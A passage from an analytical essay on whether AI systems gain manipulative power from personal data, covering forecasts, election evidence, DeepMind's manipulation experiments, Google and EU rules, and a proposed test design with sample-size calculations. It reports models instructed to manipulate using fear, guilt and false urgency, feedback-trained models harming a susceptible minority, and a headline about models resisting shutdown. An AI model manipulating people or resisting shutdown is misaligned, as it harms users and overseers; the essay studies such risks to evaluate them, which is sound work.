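Barnes's plan for training such a system also relies on pooling data from many people. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, with participants reporting their opinions after each chat. The system would learn a great deal about people in general but very little about any one person. Barnes added that someone who knew the causal structure of a person's beliefs could target that person better. This part of the forecast depends on individual levers, so it faces the same obstacles as the causal map of beliefs about vaccines.

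The evidence since 2021 is mixed. AI systems now out-argue expert human persuaders, but an everyday assistant secretly instructed to argue for or against a policy barely changed its users' views over eight weeks. Neither result confirms or refutes Barnes's forecasts, which are about whom people trust and how long they keep listening.

### Altman's prediction and the 2026 debate

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The prediction does not depend on individual levers, since a system that made the best general case to everybody would satisfy it. Altman did not specify a setting, but the part about persuasion has already come true in text conversations with willing participants.

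In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's post and accepts the laboratory results, but finds no sign of similar effects outside experiments. The main evidence is from the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had produced a late swing, it should have favoured the Republicans.

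This is weak evidence about persuasion because nobody randomly assigned the advertisements to races, and many other things can move voters or make polls miss. Behavioural logs are misleading for the same reason. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement also can't answer each objection with more facts, which was the main advantage of the systems that won in experiments.

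Tadepalli gives more informative figures for chatbots. One campaign that used a chatbot to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between 1,700 and 3,400 people per million targeted. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of them, it would gain at most 340 votes. A chatbot could therefore be extremely persuasive without visibly affecting an election.

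Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far a campaign spreads, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. The report dates from 2024, and OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, offers a similar explanation for the gap: getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving that is useful but far from transformative.

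Both writers discuss strong persuasion in general, so the missing effects are not evidence for or against individual levers. An election result combines millions of votes, so it would not show whether a system had found reliable levers for a few hundred officials. Tadepalli explicitly excludes the case trevor worries about most, in which an AI system controls a platform's recommendations. A platform already has its users' attention, so scarce attention is a much smaller obstacle for a feed than for a campaign's chatbot.

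### What DeepMind tested

Manipulation is hard to detect from elections, so experiments are important. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that researchers had no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation, even with full access to a model. One difficulty is choosing a baseline. People change their minds without any manipulation, and often for the better, so comparing their opinions before and after using a system does not show what effect the system had.

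Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, dealt with this by using a randomised comparison group. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and then learned more in one of three ways:

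- They read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- They talked for at least five turns to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive.
- They talked to the same model with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards they rated their view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. The researchers explained at the end that the group was fictitious.

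The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate and how often it succeeded. In the policy conversations, a second language model checked replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when the first model was given only the hidden goal.

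Producing more than three times as many manipulative replies did not make the model reliably more successful. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, but neither significantly outperformed the other. In the investment experiments, instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but did not significantly help it reverse views or get people to stake their bonus. In the supplement experiments, the instructions did help it reverse views.

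People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged outsiders. These are correlations, so they don't show which tactics work. A model may use guilt mainly when somebody is already resisting, which would make guilt look counterproductive even if it helped a little. Randomly assigning tactics to conversations would settle this.

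A developer therefore cannot measure the danger just by counting manipulative sentences. Tests of a model's willingness to persuade have a similar limit. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests whether models will argue for harmful causes, such as joining a terrorist group. This identifies the models that refuse, and so will not persuade anyone, but it does not show which of the others would succeed.

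Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so a developer that tests only in Britain may learn little about users in India.

Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether a model becomes more manipulative when it has information about the person it targets, and they leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. Their experiments would also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from personal data. With the three countries combined, each way of learning about a topic had roughly 1,100 participants. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points, more than five times the 0.43 points that personal data added elsewhere.

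### What Google and the EU require

Google runs such experiments partly to apply its own safety rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks. A representative said at the time that new tests with human participants would help, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's current rules. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that one could reasonably expect harm on a severe scale beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

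Google describes this level as exploratory, and the framework contains no figure for how large a change is substantial. Comparison with a world without generative AI is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous overall, but it cannot show whether the danger comes from personal data. The definition also focuses on severe harm at scale. For biological weapons and some other risks, Google has a lower level for significant but less than severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that badly harmed a small minority of users might not reach any level.

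The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is harmful manipulation, which covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts the chapter as a way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

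For each of these four risks, signatories have to:

- run evaluations that are at least state of the art,
- define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached,
- release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error, and
- keep monitoring the model after release.

The code lets developers design the tests. It does not require a comparison with and without personal data, and it sets no limit on how much influence is acceptable. But two of its general requirements suggest testing for targeting. Developers must get as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it could. If those people would hold records on their targets, a test without such records seems not to meet this requirement. Evaluations must also be scientifically rigorous, which developers can show through, for example, large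 enough samples, statistical power and control of confounding.

Monitoring after release may catch what experiments miss. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 EU officials and signatories discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. For manipulation, however, ordinary usage records have the same problems as any other behavioural log unless the developer randomises what the model does.

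Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Showing this requires evidence about a model's effects on people as well as about what it writes.

### A test of personal data

To find out whether a system gains from knowing its target, researchers could randomly assign people to conversations with the same model under four conditions. In the first three, the model has identical instructions to study a personal record and adapt to it:

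- **Own record.** The model receives the participant's real data.
- **Similar person's record.** It receives data from somebody of the same age group, sex and political party.
- **Stranger's record.** It receives data from a randomly chosen participant.
- **Best single strategy.** It receives no personal data and uses whichever general approach worked best in an earlier trial, such as supplying as many facts as possible.

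Giving the model the same instructions in every condition separates the value of the data from the effect of telling the model to adapt. The study of heart rate and pupil size could not separate the two.

Comparing a participant's own record with the best single strategy measures the personalisation gain this system achieves. Comparing it with a stranger's record shows whether the data's accuracy matters, but can make personal data look more valuable than they are. Suppose opinions move by 10.0 points with the person's own record, 9.8 with a similar person's, 9.0 with a stranger's and 10.2 with the best single strategy. The person's own record does a full point better than a stranger's because a stranger's record leads the model to send unsuitable messages. But an attacker would move opinions 0.2 points further by ignoring the data and using the best single strategy.

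Comparing a participant's own record with a similar person's helps separate group effects from anything more individual. In this example, data from someone of the same age, sex and party are nearly as useful as the participant's own, so the system has mostly learned what works on that kind of person. If the participant's own data were much more useful, the system would be using something narrower, though it might still be a trait many people share.

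The model should not mention facts from the record, because the record may belong to someone other than the participant. Whichever record it has, the model will also learn about participants from what they write, so the test measures what prior data add to a conversation. This is the right question for a platform that holds years of records. To measure what the model gains by adapting during the conversation, researchers would need another condition in which it sends messages prepared in advance.

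Researchers should fix the model, the instructions, the kinds of data, the outcome and the main comparison before they collect the results. If they independently tested 20 useless ways of using personal data, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better than the best single strategy. They should also choose the best single strategy using participants who are not in the main test, so that luck does not inflate its results.

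### How many people the test needs

The formula for comparing two messages on one person also works for comparing two groups of people. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ requires

people per group ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, this gives:

| Difference in average effect | People per group |
|---|---|
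| 0.43 points | 34,000 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 250 |

A few hundred people per group are therefore enough to rule out the large advantage that some forecasts assume, at least on average. Measuring the small advantage that experiments have found takes tens of thousands. Researchers can reduce the number by adjusting for participants' opinions before the conversation. If starting and final opinions have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance and reduces the required sample from the 34,000 people to about 12,000.

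A large developer could easily afford a test with even 34,000 people in each of two groups. At $20 an hour, ten-minute conversations with all of them would cost about $227,000 in participants' time.

### What an average can hide

If the test finds that a person's own record adds 0.4 points on average, everyone may have moved 0.4 points further, or 2% of people may have moved 20 points further while the rest were unaffected (0.02 × 20 = 0.4). In the first case, personal data make the system slightly more persuasive and put no one in special danger. The second case deserves a separate test, because training on user feedback has already produced models that behave well towards most simulated users and harmfully towards a susceptible 2%.

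One might expect the second case to show up as a wider spread of opinions. If everyone moves by the same amount, the spread does not change, and the variance stays at 20² = 400. If 2% of people move by 20 points, their movement adds

0.02 × 0.98 × 20² = 7.84

to the variance, provided that these people's opinions would otherwise have been typical. The standard deviation rises from 20.0 to 20.2. To detect so small a change, researchers would need about 80,000 people per group, more than twice as many as they need to detect the average gain.

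Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. If the people who gain most would otherwise have ended up slightly below average, their gains move them towards the middle and narrow the spread of outcomes. A correlation of just −0.07 between people's outcomes without their own record and the size of their gain would cancel the increase in spread. The groups contain different people, so researchers can't measure this correlation from the data.

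Measuring the same people repeatedly gets round this problem, because luck varies from one conversation to the next while a reliable lever keeps working. Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 conversations about 40 different issues. In a random half of them, the model has the person's own record, and in the other half it uses the best single strategy. If each person's results vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

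20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points

The researchers note everyone whose difference is above 15 points. A few months later, they give those people another 40 conversations and count how many exceed 15 points again. The table shows the expected results under three patterns with the same average gain of 0.4 points.

| How the gain varies | Above 15 points the first time | Above 15 points both times |
|---|---|---|
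| Everyone gains 0.4 points | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8 points | 17 | 0.7 |
| 2% of people gain 20 points, the rest nothing | 24 | 12 |

After the first round, each of the three patterns produces a list of people who appear susceptible, and most of the people on the first two lists are there mainly by luck. The second round removes nearly everyone from those lists but keeps about 12 of the 20 people who really are susceptible. The second round can also distinguish a few large effects from many modest ones, even though the last two patterns add exactly the same amount to the variance.

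The first round would take each person almost seven hours over several weeks and cost about $133,000 in total at $20 an hour. The second round would add very little to the cost because it involves so few people. Researchers would have to randomise the order of the conversations and check whether people become tired or suspicious, as they may when an adviser keeps pushing them in one direction.

The delay before the second round matters, since a person who responded strongly in March because of a divorce or a lost job may not do so in June. If someone passes the first round and fails the second, luck is the most likely explanation, but a temporary weakness is also possible. To tell these apart, researchers could give part of the sample the second round within days and the rest after several months. If many more people pass after days than after months, some of the susceptibility was real but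 short-lived.

### What the test would miss

If nobody passed both rounds, researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.5% of people gain 20 points from this system's use of their data. An average effect would support only a much weaker claim. But for a service with 100 million users, 0.5% is half a million people. Ruling out a share ten times smaller would take ten times as many participants.

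The test also looks for people whom messages based on their personal data can sway on many issues, so it could miss someone who is easy to sway on only one issue in 40, such as the safety of a sick child. To find that kind of lever, researchers would have to try the same few appeals on the same person repeatedly, and many appeals lose their force once the person has heard them.

A more basic limit is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products because researchers may not do participants real harm. Researchers should be most reluctant to test targeted manipulation on the people most at risk from it, such as those in a mental health crisis. A test can use a harmless choice, such as one between two equally good charities, but a method that sways people there may fail when they have more to lose.

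If some people pass both rounds, researchers can look for what their records have in common and use it to predict who will pass in a new sample. If the prediction works, an attacker could identify susceptible people without first holding 40 conversations with each of them, but a developer could also train its model to take particular care with that group. If nothing predicts who passes, an attacker would have to experiment on each target separately, and could go only as fast as that person provides feedback.

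Forecasters could use the same design to make falsifiable predictions. Someone who shares trevor's view might predict that by the end of 2028, a system with a year of platform records will beat the best single strategy by at least 20 points on one person in 20, and will do so again on the same people three months later. Altman's prediction could come true even if the system never did this with anyone.
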